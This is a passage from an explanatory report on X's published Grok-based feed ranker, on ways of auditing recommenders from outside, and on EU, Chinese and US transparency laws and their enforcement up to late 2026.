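On 10 January 2026 Musk promised to publish the new algorithm within seven days and to do so again every four weeks, according to PPC Land (2026). The code appeared on 20 January. The new ranker is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and X adapted it from its Grok-1 model. Like Meta's HSTU, it uses a record of the user's past actions. X wrote in the accompanying notes that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system".

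The notes list 15 predicted actions and give the form of the value formula, but not its weights. X said it had left the weights out "for security reasons", although Twitter had published the equivalent numbers three years earlier.

X prevents the candidate posts from influencing one another inside the network, so a post's score depends on the user and the post but not on the rest of the batch. Anyone who could run the live model could therefore alter one post and rerun it without changing the other scores. The model is harder to interpret because X looks up embeddings by hashing, the memory-saving method that Google's advertising team had rejected, so unrelated items can share stored numbers. X uses several hash functions for each lookup, which makes two items less likely to share all their stored numbers.

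Quite a few heuristics remain. The same notes list ten filters that run before scoring and two that run after, covering things like muted words, blocked authors and several branches of one conversation. The system also still adjusts scores for repeated authors and for accounts the user doesn't follow, and people choose the weights. If a filter removed a post because it contained a muted word, studying the transformer wouldn't reveal the reason.

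### A model outsiders could run

X lists its next update under 15 May, more than 16 weeks after the first. It included a small trained model and a script that runs both stages, finding posts and then ranking them. The model has embeddings of 256 numbers and two transformer layers. A typical layer of that width has roughly 800,000 parameters (about 12 × 256²), so the two layers would take around 6 megabytes. The whole archive is about 3 gigabytes, so nearly all of it must be something else, presumably mostly embeddings.

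Outsiders could use the small model to confirm that the code works and to see its inputs and outputs, but not to find out how X ranks a particular post, because the two-layer demonstration model can score the post quite differently from the production model.

arasmehmet's *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed* also identifies a step in the May code that guesses the viewer's gender and attaches a confidence score to the guess, so the January statement should not be taken to mean that X no longer labels its users. An auditor looking for sensitive information could find this step only in the code. To learn whether the guess changes anyone's feed, the auditor would have to alter it and rerun the live model.

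| | March 2023 | January 2026 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranker | Neural network with many hand-made features | Grok-based transformer using past actions | Same | Same, with the code used in production |
| Weights in the value formula | Published separately | Withheld | Withheld | Published |
| Trained model | Withheld | Withheld | Small demonstration model | Live parameters still withheld |
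| Data it learned from | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | Synthetic substitute |
| Can outsiders recompute a real post's score? | No | No | No | No |

### "Redacted" code

In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called both the 2023 code and the January release "redacted". It troubled him that the releases led people to think they could use the code for auditing or oversight, which he considered impossible. He also thought that X's own engineers were becoming less able to understand its decisions as neural networks made more of them. Lazzaroni, who wanted to reproduce X's recommendations in his simulations, complained that he had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needs.

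Musk's defence was that the algorithm was "dumb" but people could at least watch X improve it, and that "no other social media companies do this". Engadget agreed that no other major network had opened parts of its recommender in this way. But X can be more open about its code than Instagram or TikTok without contradicting anything Thickstun said, because he was asking whether the release was enough for an audit.

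Both researchers spoke before May, and X has since answered some of their criticism. According to Antipov, on 13 August it added the working weights, the ranker's production and training code, and made-up data for experiments. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes Keith Coleman, X's head of product, as saying that people could now run some of these systems outside the company.

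Lazzaroni's main objection still stands. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August code, lists several things X left out, including the ranker's live parameters, the code that assembles a user's history, the instructions given to the model that labels content, and several cut-off values. Training a substitute ranker doesn't solve this. Narayanan argued in 2023 that the data matter much more than the code, because two algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two sets of data. A copy of X's ranker trained on made-up users learns how those users behave. If right-wing posts draw more angry replies on the real X, the copy won't learn that pattern unless somebody wrote it into the made-up data.

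### What the August weights allow

The hand-written rules are now easy to check. The reductions for an author's repeated posts, for example, fit a single formula:

multiplier for the kth extra post = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ

JOPR found other rules that no user could have worked out from a feed. Replies and reposts from accounts a user follows get the same 0.75 multiplier as posts from strangers, so a reply from someone the user follows needs a third more predicted engagement than an original post by the same person to reach the same score. Another rule can lift one post from an author with under 1,000 followers to about 15th place. Separate visibility rules apply 26 more checks to a stranger's post than to a post by someone the user follows, which could explain why some authors keep their regular readers but stop reaching anyone else.

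The weights also show that the company has changed what it rewards. Narayanan was pleased that Twitter seemed not to use passive signals in 2023, such as whether a user pauses over a tweet. His reason was that people pause over things they would never choose to see. X now gives a weight of 0.004 to each predicted second of viewing. On the raw numbers, ten expected seconds add 0.04 to a post's score, as much as an 8% chance of a like.

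Weights can go out of date quickly. Peter Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on "Not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in early December, with three values in between. Mick describes this as a larger penalty, but only the relative sizes of the weights affect the order of posts, since doubling them all would leave the order unchanged. The weight on a like also rose, from 0.5 to 0.708, so a predicted "Not interested" went from cancelling out 86 predicted likes to cancelling out 79. It did become a larger penalty relative to a predicted reply to a friend's post, whose weight stayed at 20.

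X cited security when it withheld the weights in January, and it may have been worried about manipulation. Marketers did start to study the August release, and Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, reported on advice for working within the system. In November X added labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks, aiming to ignore its predictions of those actions when it ranks such posts. Nobody has shown that publication made this bait more common, and it also existed when the weights were secret. X's decision to publish suggests that it came to think it could manage the risk. Narayanan had similarly argued in 2023 that a platform can detect gaming and design its ranker to resist it.

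### Is this the code that runs?

Mick couldn't tell whether the new penalty for bait was active, because the public code leaves out the last switch that controls it.

Outsiders also can't tell whether X's servers run the published code. Musk promised in July 2026 that X would invite third parties to compare the published code with what its servers run, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). X also let some academics see the ranking code before the August release, though Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, reports that it did not name them. Reading the code isn't enough to make the comparison Musk promised. A reviewer would need to run real requests through the public code with the live model and settings, and check whether it returns the same posts in the same order as X does.

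In a trial that began in August, X lets selected users download a file of the labels it applied to their account and posts over the past month that might have limited their visibility. Social Media Today notes that the file takes some work to interpret. A label can explain why a post was held back from strangers. If there are no labels, the ranker is the likely cause, but the file doesn't explain the ranker's predictions.

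### Audits that need no code

Researchers can also ignore the code and compare what the system shows to different people. They have three main ways of doing this.

The first is to create test accounts that differ in a single action, as Kaplan and colleagues did on TikTok. The main costs are numbers and realism. Suppose an auditor wants to detect a rise in political posts from 10% of a feed to 12%. A common rule of thumb for the number of posts needed in each group is

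n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the average share, 11%, and d is the difference, two percentage points. That comes to about 3,900 posts, or 20 accounts a side if each collects 200. The real number would be higher, because posts in one feed resemble each other and so carry less information than independent ones. A test account also has no friends and no long history, so its feed may be unlike anything a real person sees.

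The second way is to ask people to donate their data, by downloading their records or installing a browser extension that copies what they see. Smitha Milli and colleagues did this with about 800 Twitter users in February 2023, for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). They compared the tweets Twitter picked for each person with the newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Among political tweets, 62% of Twitter's picks expressed anger, compared with 52% of the newest ones, and 46% were hostile to the other political side, compared with 38%. The participants did not prefer the political tweets that Twitter picked. Comparing both sets of tweets for the same person controls for differences among the volunteers, but not for differences between volunteers and people who don't volunteer. Browser extensions also miss what people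 see in the phone app.

The third way is an experiment on real users, and the platform itself is in the best position to run one. Twitter had kept a random group of users, including nearly two million daily active accounts, on a feed sorted by time since 2016. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues, most of them at Twitter, used this group in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) to measure how much the ranked feed amplified politicians in seven countries:

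amplification = (reach in the ranked group / reach in the time-sorted group) − 1

after adjusting for the size of the groups. In Canada, amplification was 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives. In the United Kingdom, it was 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives. The mainstream right had the larger figure in six of the seven countries, with Germany as the exception. The researchers found no evidence that the ranked feed favoured the far left or far right over moderate parties.

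Twitter's researchers had the code, the weights, the trained model and the data, but still couldn't say why this happened. Parties might have used the platform differently, their opponents might have quoted them more, or the ranker might have learned something else that correlated with party. The researchers also couldn't cleanly compare the ranked feed with a Twitter that had no ranking, because people in the time-sorted group still saw tweets that others had written, shared or replied to after using a ranked feed.

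Because X lets users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, outsiders have since been able to run a large experiment without the company's help. In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to one of the two feeds for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one used X more, and their opinions on some issues became more conservative. Moving people the other way had no comparable effect. A partial explanation is that users who saw the ranked feed had started following conservative activists and kept following them after it was switched off.

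This experiment is stronger evidence than a count of posts, because random assignment makes it possible to measure the feed's effect on people's opinions. But it tested a ranker that X no longer uses. When the results appeared in February 2026, X had already moved to the Grok-based system, which the European Commission was investigating.

### Effects without causes

None of these methods requires an interpretable model. Milli's and Gauthier's teams would have run the same comparisons if Twitter had used logistic regression, and their results would have been just as reliable. Researchers need enough feeds and a fair comparison to show that a feed favours one party or that a button works. The loss of interpretability since 2010 has therefore hindered outside auditors much less than it has hindered engineers.

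The methods have limits that a more readable model would not remove. An audit covers only the people, topics and weeks that the researchers chose, so finding no bias against one group is little evidence about another. Researchers can also mistake a change in the world for a change in the system, for instance if an election begins halfway through the audit.

A readable model would help most with finding the cause of a bias. If auditors found that X favours right-wing posts, the cause could be angry replies, as the researcher at Leibniz-HBI suggested. But X might also be finding more such posts in the candidate stage, or the ranker might have learned that many users pause over them. Each would produce the same lean but need a different remedy. To test the effect of replies, an engineer could set the reply weight to that of a like, rescore a sample of real feeds and see whether the lean shrinks.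 Since August 2026 outsiders have had the formula and the weights for this test, but they still lack the live model's predictions for real users.

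## What transparency laws require

A law can require a company to give outsiders information they lack, such as its live model's predictions. Nearly all the laws on recommenders require a company to describe its system or let somebody test it, and a company can do either with a fully neural ranker. By contrast, lending law, especially in the United States, requires a specific reason for each refusal, which limits the models a lender can use.

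### The main parameters

Article 27 of the DSA applies to online platforms that use a recommender, except those run by small companies. The text the Council of the EU adopted in 2022 requires a platform to set out in its terms and conditions, in plain language, the "main parameters" of its recommender and any options users have to change them. The platform must explain why the system suggests certain information, giving at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance.

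The "main parameters" that the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to disclose are criteria such as watch history or location, not the values a model learns in training. Freshfields' *Algorithmic transparency under the DSA* notes that a platform doesn't have to list every criterion.

A company with a fully neural ranker can therefore comply by truthfully stating that it orders videos mainly by what the user has watched and liked. The same statement would be true of most rival apps, and it would remain true after an update that changed every user's feed.

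Relative importance is harder to explain. A company chooses the weights in its value formula, so it can easily say why replies count for more than likes. But it can't look up the importance of the ranker's inputs, and different methods of measuring that importance can give different results, as they did at Airbnb. Article 27 doesn't specify a method, so two companies with identical rankers could publish different lists in good faith.

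An older EU law, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2019), comes closer to requiring faithful explanations. It protects businesses that depend on marketplaces, app stores and search engines. These services must disclose the main parameters of their rankings and give sellers an adequate understanding of whether, how and "to what extent" the rankings take account of the characteristics of their goods. They don't have to disclose their algorithms, but they can't withhold the main parameters for commercial reasons. A recital, one of the introductory notes that guide how courts read an EU law, adds that the description should be based on "actual data" about how relevant each parameter is.

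It is difficult to describe "to what extent" a neural ranker relies on a given parameter. In Airbnb's two-tower network, the effect of price varied from listing to listing, so a host who reads that price is a main parameter doesn't learn whether to lower their own. Airbnb could show each host a curve of how price affects their listing's ranking, but the regulation requires only a general description.

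Most of the 2019 regulation may be repealed. The European Commission proposed the repeal in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. It argued that the DSA has made much of the regulation redundant, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). The Council's negotiating mandate, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, keeps the repeal. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, but Parliament still had no position a few days later, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026).

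The repeal could leave a gap for search engines, because Article 27 doesn't cover them, according to Freshfields. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, would fill part of that gap. Franck and Peitz (2026) find in *Recommendation Power* that the act constrains how recommenders are designed through its duties on ranking, data and transparency, but doesn't regulate the power to recommend as such. The act also relies on the 2019 regulation to define services such as search engines, so legislators would have to amend the act before the repeal, as Göhsl (2026) points out in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*.

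### Risks and audits

The DSA's heavier duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list of these services, with ChatGPT listed as a search engine, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026).

Under Article 34, these companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year. The risks fall into four groups:

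- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom of expression
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- harm to public health, minors and well-being, and gender-based violence

The companies must consider how the design of their recommenders influences each risk. Article 35 then requires them to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they find, which can include testing and changing the recommender. *Explaining systemic risk* (Rijo, 2026) distinguishes managing these risks from moderation. Moderators decide whether to remove an individual illegal post, while a systemic risk arises if the recommender, the advertising system and the app's design together spread such posts widely.

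A company can do all this without being able to interpret its ranker. Huszár's team at Twitter measured how much the feed amplified politicians but did not find out why, and a risk assessment could use the same method. A company can sometimes also reduce a risk without tracing its cause through the model, as Facebook tried to do when it cut the weight on reshares. But a company that doesn't know the cause may choose the wrong remedy.

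Some of the listed risks, such as harm to an election, would be hard to assess even with an interpretable ranker, because A/B tests don't detect them.

Companies must also assess risks before they launch a "functionality" that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. It is unclear whether a new ranker counts as a functionality if the app looks the same afterwards. Even if it does, a company could transform the feed through many small launches, none of them critical enough to require an assessment.

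Article 34 requires companies to keep the supporting documents for at least three years and to hand them to regulators on request. According to a recital, these include data on the testing of algorithms. A regulator might therefore be able to see the A/B tests that led a company to replace one ranker with another, and any harm that the company measured and accepted.

Article 37 also requires an independent audit at least once a year, at the company's expense. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with its duties under the DSA, including those in Articles 27, 34 and 35, and gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The company must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer the auditor's questions. If the auditor can't check something, they must explain why in the report.

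This access is enough to test a company's Article 27 statement. If the terms say that watch history matters most, the auditor could have the company blank out users' watch histories and rescore a sample of real feeds, see how much the order changes, and then repeat the test with location and the other inputs. The test works on both neural rankers and logistic regression, although a ranker may behave oddly on inputs unlike any in its training data. The article doesn't require this test, so the value of an audit depends heavily on which tests the auditor chooses to run.

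### A feed without profiling

Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their interests or behaviour. The text of Article 38 adopted in 2022 covered only platforms, but the later wording in Prighter's *Recommender systems* also covers the largest search engines.

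This restricts what a ranker may know about the user, and has nothing to do with whether anyone can read it:

| | Uses the person's history | Ignores the person's history |
|---|---|---|
| **Readable** | Amazon's item-to-item method | Newest posts first |
| **Unreadable** | Meta's HSTU | A neural network that predicts what the average user will watch |

Only the designs in the right-hand column could serve as the version without profiling. Amazon's method is among the easiest to trace, but it wouldn't qualify because it infers what a customer wants from their purchases. A neural network with billions of parameters would qualify if it used only facts about the videos.

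In practice, companies often offer a chronological feed, which is also easy to interpret. Where users have a choice of feeds, Article 27 requires companies to let them switch at any time within the part of the app that shows the ranked items. But Article 38 requires companies only to offer an option, so they can keep their most profitable ranker as the default. The article's effect therefore depends on how many people switch.

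### What regulators and researchers can ask for

Article 40 requires more transparency than any other part of the DSA. At a regulator's request, a large platform must explain "the design, logic, the functioning and the testing" of its algorithms, including its recommenders. The regulator can also demand any data it needs to check compliance.

A company can explain how it built a neural ranker, which data it used, what it trained the ranker to predict and how it tested the result. But if "logic" means the path from one user's history to one score, the company may be unable to describe it in words. The article doesn't say how detailed the explanation must be. A regulator can ask for data instead. For example, with the predicted probabilities behind a sample of feeds, it could run the test of the reply weight that outsiders can't run on X.

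Researchers can also apply for data, but only to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. The platform then has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that access would endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it has to propose an alternative, and a national regulator decides. A 2023 Verfassungsblog article argues that such research adds scrutiny beyond risk assessments and audits, and gives auditors evidence.

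### China's filing system

China's rules for recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022. They apply to far more companies than the DSA's heavier duties do, and they mention interpretability directly. Article 12, in the translation by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, encourages companies to improve the "transparency and understandability" of their ranking and selection rules. The Chinese term translated as "understandability" can also mean interpretability. But Article 12 doesn't require these improvements, and the rules set no penalty for failing to make them.

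The binding duties resemble those in the DSA. Companies must tell users that they use recommendation algorithms, and must publish the algorithms' basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms. They must let users turn off either personalisation or the recommendations themselves, and choose or delete the "user tags" behind personalised recommendations. They must also give an explanation when an algorithm has a major influence on a user's rights and interests.

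China's duty on tags suits older rankers, which store a user's interests by name. If a system stores "football" as a tag, a user can delete it and the ranker will stop using it. HSTU doesn't need such tags. A company using a similar model in China could offer an editor like Instagram's, which translates between topics and the model, but deleting a topic would work only as well as the translation.

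Within ten working days of launch, services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must also file the type of algorithm, where they use it, a self-assessment and the text they intend to publish. They must report any changes within ten working days. China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022) describes the public website where people can look up these filings.

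In August 2022 China's internet regulator published summaries of 30 filed algorithms, including those of Douyin and Alibaba's shopping site Taobao. The summaries were short and general. According to Douyin's, for instance, the app inferred users' interests from actions such as clicks, comments and likes. An Article 27 statement contains roughly the same information. The self-assessments may be more informative, but the public can't read them.

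Kuaishou launched OneRec while these rules were in force. China officially encourages understandable ranking, but its companies have produced some of the least interpretable recommenders in use. The filing duty evidently didn't prevent this, though it may still help the regulator supervise these systems.

### American feed laws and bills

Members of Congress have proposed similar rules since at least 2019. The Filter Bubble Transparency Act would make platforms tell users when a ranker relies on personal data they did not expressly provide for that purpose (an "opaque algorithm"), and let them switch to an "input-transparent" version that doesn't. As with Article 38, the test is which data the ranker uses, so an "input-transparent" ranker could be a neural network that nobody can interpret.

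In July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for a package on children's online safety that included this proposal. The House of Representatives didn't vote on it before that Congress ended, and senators reintroduced the package's main bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, in 2025. Another bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, would give approved researchers access to platforms' data, much as Article 40 does.

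Some states have passed their own laws. A 2021 Texas law requires large platforms to disclose how they target and promote content and how they use ranking algorithms. A 2024 Minnesota law requires less familiar disclosures, including how platforms judge the quality of content and what experiments they run on users. Outsiders could learn more about a neural ranker from the results of those experiments than from a list of its inputs, because the results show what changed when the company altered the ranker.

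In 2024, New York and California passed laws barring platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. Broadly, an addictive feed is one that selects posts using information about the user or their device. New York's attorney general proposed rules in September 2025, and the state's ban takes effect 180 days after she issues the final version. California's law at first covered users whom a platform knows to be minors. From January 2027, it is due to cover anyone the platform hasn't reasonably determined to be an adult. Industry groups have challenged several state laws in court.

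A company can comply with these restrictions by changing the data about minors that its ranker uses, without explaining the ranker to anyone.

### When a person is owed a reason

EU law already requires individual reasons for some ranking decisions. Under the 2019 regulation, a marketplace that restricts a seller's listing, including by demoting it, must tell the seller which facts led to the decision and which of its published grounds applies. Article 17 of the DSA requires similar statements for other users when a platform demotes their posts for breaking the law or its terms. Neither duty applies when a listing or post ranks low only because of its score. For example, a marketplace does not have to give a seller a reason when a listing falls to page nine because a new ranker predicts fewer sales.

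The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a broader right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes certain decisions about them automatically. The EU's highest court explained what this right means in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated their credit as too weak.

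In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU says that a company that automatically assesses someone's credit must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The Court suggested telling the person how much the result would have changed if their data had been different. A company that claims trade secrets must show the information to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

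The words "actually applied" in effect require an explanation to be faithful, which Article 27 doesn't do explicitly. But the Court didn't require an interpretable model. Engineers can change the income entered for a customer, rerun a neural network and truthfully report that the customer would have passed with €200 more a month. Several other changes might also have reversed the decision, and the company would have to choose which to report.

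The judgment has little effect on most recommendations. As Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains, the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover those made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects. Under an earlier judgment, the first condition is broad enough that a credit score counts as a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Most feed recommendations fail the second condition, because showing someone another holiday video affects them far less than refusing them a phone contract. European data protection authorities said in 2018 that targeted adverts typically don't have a significant enough effect either, though they might if, for example, they exploit a vulnerable person. The rules would more plausibly cover a ranker that decides which job adverts someone sees.

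### How American lenders explain a refusal

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, people who are refused credit have been entitled to the specific reasons since the 1970s. Regulation B, which implements the act, says that a lender can't just answer that the applicant's score was too low. The reasons must be the principal ones and must describe factors that the lender actually considered. The official commentary adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and that the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

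This is easy with a scorecard, the traditional credit model, which gives an applicant points for each factor and adds them up. The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. Both compare the applicant's points with an average:

shortfall on a factor = average points on that factor − applicant's points

One method takes the average over applicants who only just passed, and the other takes it over all applicants. In this invented example, the pass mark is 100 and the applicant scores 80:

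| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 44 | 4 | 48 | 8 |
| Card balances | 15 | 22 | 7 | 33 | **18** |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 24 | **14** | 20 | 10 |
| Recent applications | 15 | 12 | −3 | 17 | 2 |
| **Total** | **80** | **102** | **22** | **118** | **38** |

The first method ranks the length of the applicant's credit history first, and the second ranks their card balances first. Both methods are exact, and the commentary allows both. Even with a fully readable model, then, the "principal reason" depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with. But the lender can show precisely where each reason came from, and an applicant who never had card debt can see that something is wrong if the lender cites card balances.

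A neural network doesn't assign a set number of points to each factor. Lenders who want to use one can calculate reasons with a post-hoc method, or restrict the network so that reasons are easier to derive. Equifax, a credit bureau, restricted the network in a product it announced in 2018. The network is monotonic, like one of Airbnb's failed designs, so an improvement in a factor can never lower the score. Without this restriction, a notice could cite a factor as a reason and the applicant's score could fall when they improved it.

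The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the act against many lenders, warned in May 2022 that lenders must give specific reasons however complex their models are. It added that lenders who use post-hoc explanations must be able to check that those explanations are accurate, which may be impossible with less interpretable models. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025 and proposed in November 2025 to narrow Regulation B's rules on discrimination. Neither step removed the duty to give reasons, which only Congress can repeal because it is in the act itself.

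Credit models stayed fairly readable only partly because of the law. Bank supervisors also expect lenders to validate their models, and a credit file already consists of named features, the kind of data on which Rudin says simple models often do as well as complex ones. A lender may therefore lose less performance by keeping a readable model than YouTube would. But the duty to give specific reasons still limits the lender's choice, because it can't refuse people using a model that doesn't produce such reasons, however much the model would earn. Article 27 places no comparable condition on a new ranker.

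### The case for each approach

Supporters of disclosure can point out that the reasons given to individual users don't reveal how a system affects a population. Even if X truthfully told every user that it had shown them a post because they were likely to reply, no single user could tell from this whether the feed favoured one party. Researchers would have to compare many feeds, as Huszár's and Gauthier's teams did, and Article 40 could give them better data.

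Giving reasons would also be harder for a feed than for a loan decision. A lender compares each applicant with a pass mark, but a post's position depends on the other candidate posts, so a full explanation has to cover why those scored lower, as well as any filters and adverts. The recommender makes hundreds of such choices each time someone opens the app, and few users would read the explanations. Specific reasons could also help spammers learn which changes raise a post's score.

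The argument for requiring reasons for individual decisions is that a company can satisfy a disclosure law with a statement that is true but nearly useless. A person given a specific reason can check it against facts they know and challenge it if the company has the wrong data. Reasons also cost more to produce when a model is unreadable, so requiring them gives companies a motive they otherwise lack to keep models traceable. That motive disappears if regulators accept any plausible explanation, so the law needs someone to check that the reasons match how the model made its decisions.

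For most of what a feed shows, access for auditors and researchers seems more useful than a reason for every item, because one video does little harm compared with what a biased system may do. Reasons make more sense for people who depend on a ranker for their income. A law could let sellers and creators demand a reason when their reach falls sharply, even if they have broken no rule. A company with a neural ranker could look for the reason by changing facts about the post and rerunning the system. The rerun would have to include candidate generation, because the ranker may never have scored the post.

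## What enforcement has changed

By early December 2026, enforcement of the DSA had led one company to change a label and several to promise better disclosures or controls. No public evidence shows that it had led any company to change a ranker. The cases that came closest to this, over TikTok's feed and over Facebook and Instagram, were still at a preliminary stage.

As Peers explains, the European Commission can ask a large platform for information, open an investigation, issue a preliminary finding and reach a final decision. Only the final decision can bring a fine, of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, and an order to change. A company that receives a preliminary finding can read the evidence and dispute it, and need not change anything in the meantime. It can also end a case early by offering commitments, which the Commission makes binding.

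| Action | Status | What it has changed |
|---|---|---|
| AliExpress, June 2025 | Binding commitments | Promised clearer ranking information and an opt-out from personalisation |
| Meta, Dutch court, October 2025 | Court order | Ordered a feed setting that stays as the user left it |
| X, December 2025 | Final decision, under appeal | One label; better disclosures due by January 2027 |
| X's recommender, extended January 2026 | Investigation | Nothing yet |
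| Facebook and Instagram, July 2026 | Preliminary finding | Nothing yet |
| AliExpress, July 2026 | Final decision | Required an action plan by October |
| TikTok's "rabbit holes", November 2026 | Preliminary finding | Nothing yet |

### The fine on X

The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, in its first final decision under the DSA. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes a paid blue checkmark that deceived users and an advert repository that was too opaque and unreliable to study. The remaining breach was X's failure to give researchers access to data. A blog post, *European Commission hits Elon Musk's microblog X with 120 million Euro fine* (2025), attributes €45 million of the fine to the checkmark, €40 million to researchers' access and €35 million to the repository. By that breakdown, none of the fine was for how X ranks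 posts.

X has since changed the label on its checkmarks from "verified" to "premium", according to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). The other changes, none of which requires X to alter its ranker, are in a plan that the Commission accepted in July 2026. X agreed to make its advert repository faster and easier to search, give eligible researchers free access to public data, and stop using its terms of service to forbid them from scraping (automatically collecting) public posts. X has six months to do this and must then commission an outside audit.

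The European Board for Digital Services, which advises the Commission on behalf of national regulators, found X's plan to comply with the Digital Services Act insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission accepted the plan anyway but clarified several points in response. X appealed against the fine in February, and the appeal continues.

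The Board had some reason to worry about audits. On 3 December 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), this risk had stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four yearly risk reports. The DSA requires outside auditors to check compliance with the same duties every year. If the Commission is right, either the auditors missed the problem or Meta failed to fix it after they pointed it out. An auditor can reach a favourable opinion by confirming that Meta wrote a risk assessment, even when counting the scam adverts would have led to a different opinion.

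### What researchers have obtained

Before the fine, researchers could no longer collect X's data independently, and X's own application process was full of obstacles, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The data included how many views and likes posts received.

Such data help answer some questions about a ranker. If one party writes 25% of the political posts in a sample and gets 40% of the views, a researcher can report the gap but can't tell whether X's ranker caused it or the party just has more followers. To separate the two, researchers need a comparison like the one Milli's team made with volunteers' feeds. X doesn't promise them the data for that in its plan.

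Vetted researchers have been able to apply for non-public data since 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. This data could eventually include records of what a ranker showed people. Days earlier, the Commission had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made even public data too hard to get. Meta denied any breach. TikTok said relaxing its safeguards could conflict with the GDPR.

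### A ranker that changed during its investigation

The European Commission has been investigating X's recommender since December 2023. Two years later, X replaced its ranker with the Grok-based transformer. The Commission extended the case on 26 January 2026, six days after X published the new code (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

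X no longer runs the 2023 ranker, so any conclusion about how it weighed its features would be out of date. A measurement of what the feed showed people would be out of date too, but investigators could repeat it on the new ranker with the same method. This is a practical reason to measure effects when an investigation lasts longer than the model.

On the same day, the Commission opened a separate investigation into the Grok chatbot, which users had asked to produce sexualised images of real people. The Commission is examining, among other things, whether X met its duty to submit a risk assessment before launching Grok's functions on the platform. In its notice, the Commission raises this duty for the chatbot but not for the new ranker, so it is still unclear whether replacing a ranker counts as launching a new functionality.

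Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports that users generated at least 23,000 sexualised images of children with Grok. Vergnolle doubts that regulators will be able to enforce the law against more contested harms if they can't enforce it in this case. A feed that repeats lawful videos is among the most contested of these harms.

### AliExpress and the duty to explain ranking

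Only one of these EU cases has produced a binding promise to explain a recommender better. In June 2025 AliExpress, Alibaba's international marketplace, made commitments in six areas. These included clearer information on how it ranks products and a way to opt out of personalisation, according to CADE's *AliExpress agrees to binding EU rules on data and transparency*. The DSA already required both, so the commitments mainly made these requirements easier for the Commission to enforce.

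A clearer statement can still be wrong, so someone would have to test it, as Mousavi and colleagues did with TikTok's stated reasons.

In July 2026 the Commission also fined AliExpress €550 million, much more than it fined X, for failing to assess and reduce systemic risks in a case about illegal products. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026) lists the recommender among the things the Commission scrutinised, along with staffing, detection systems and controls on counterfeits. AliExpress called the fine "disproportionate" and said it ignored improvements the company had made. The company had until 20 October to submit an action plan, according to Fortune (2026). The Commission has therefore examined a recommender in a final decision, but as one of several routes by which illegal goods reached buyers.

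### A Dutch court and the reset button

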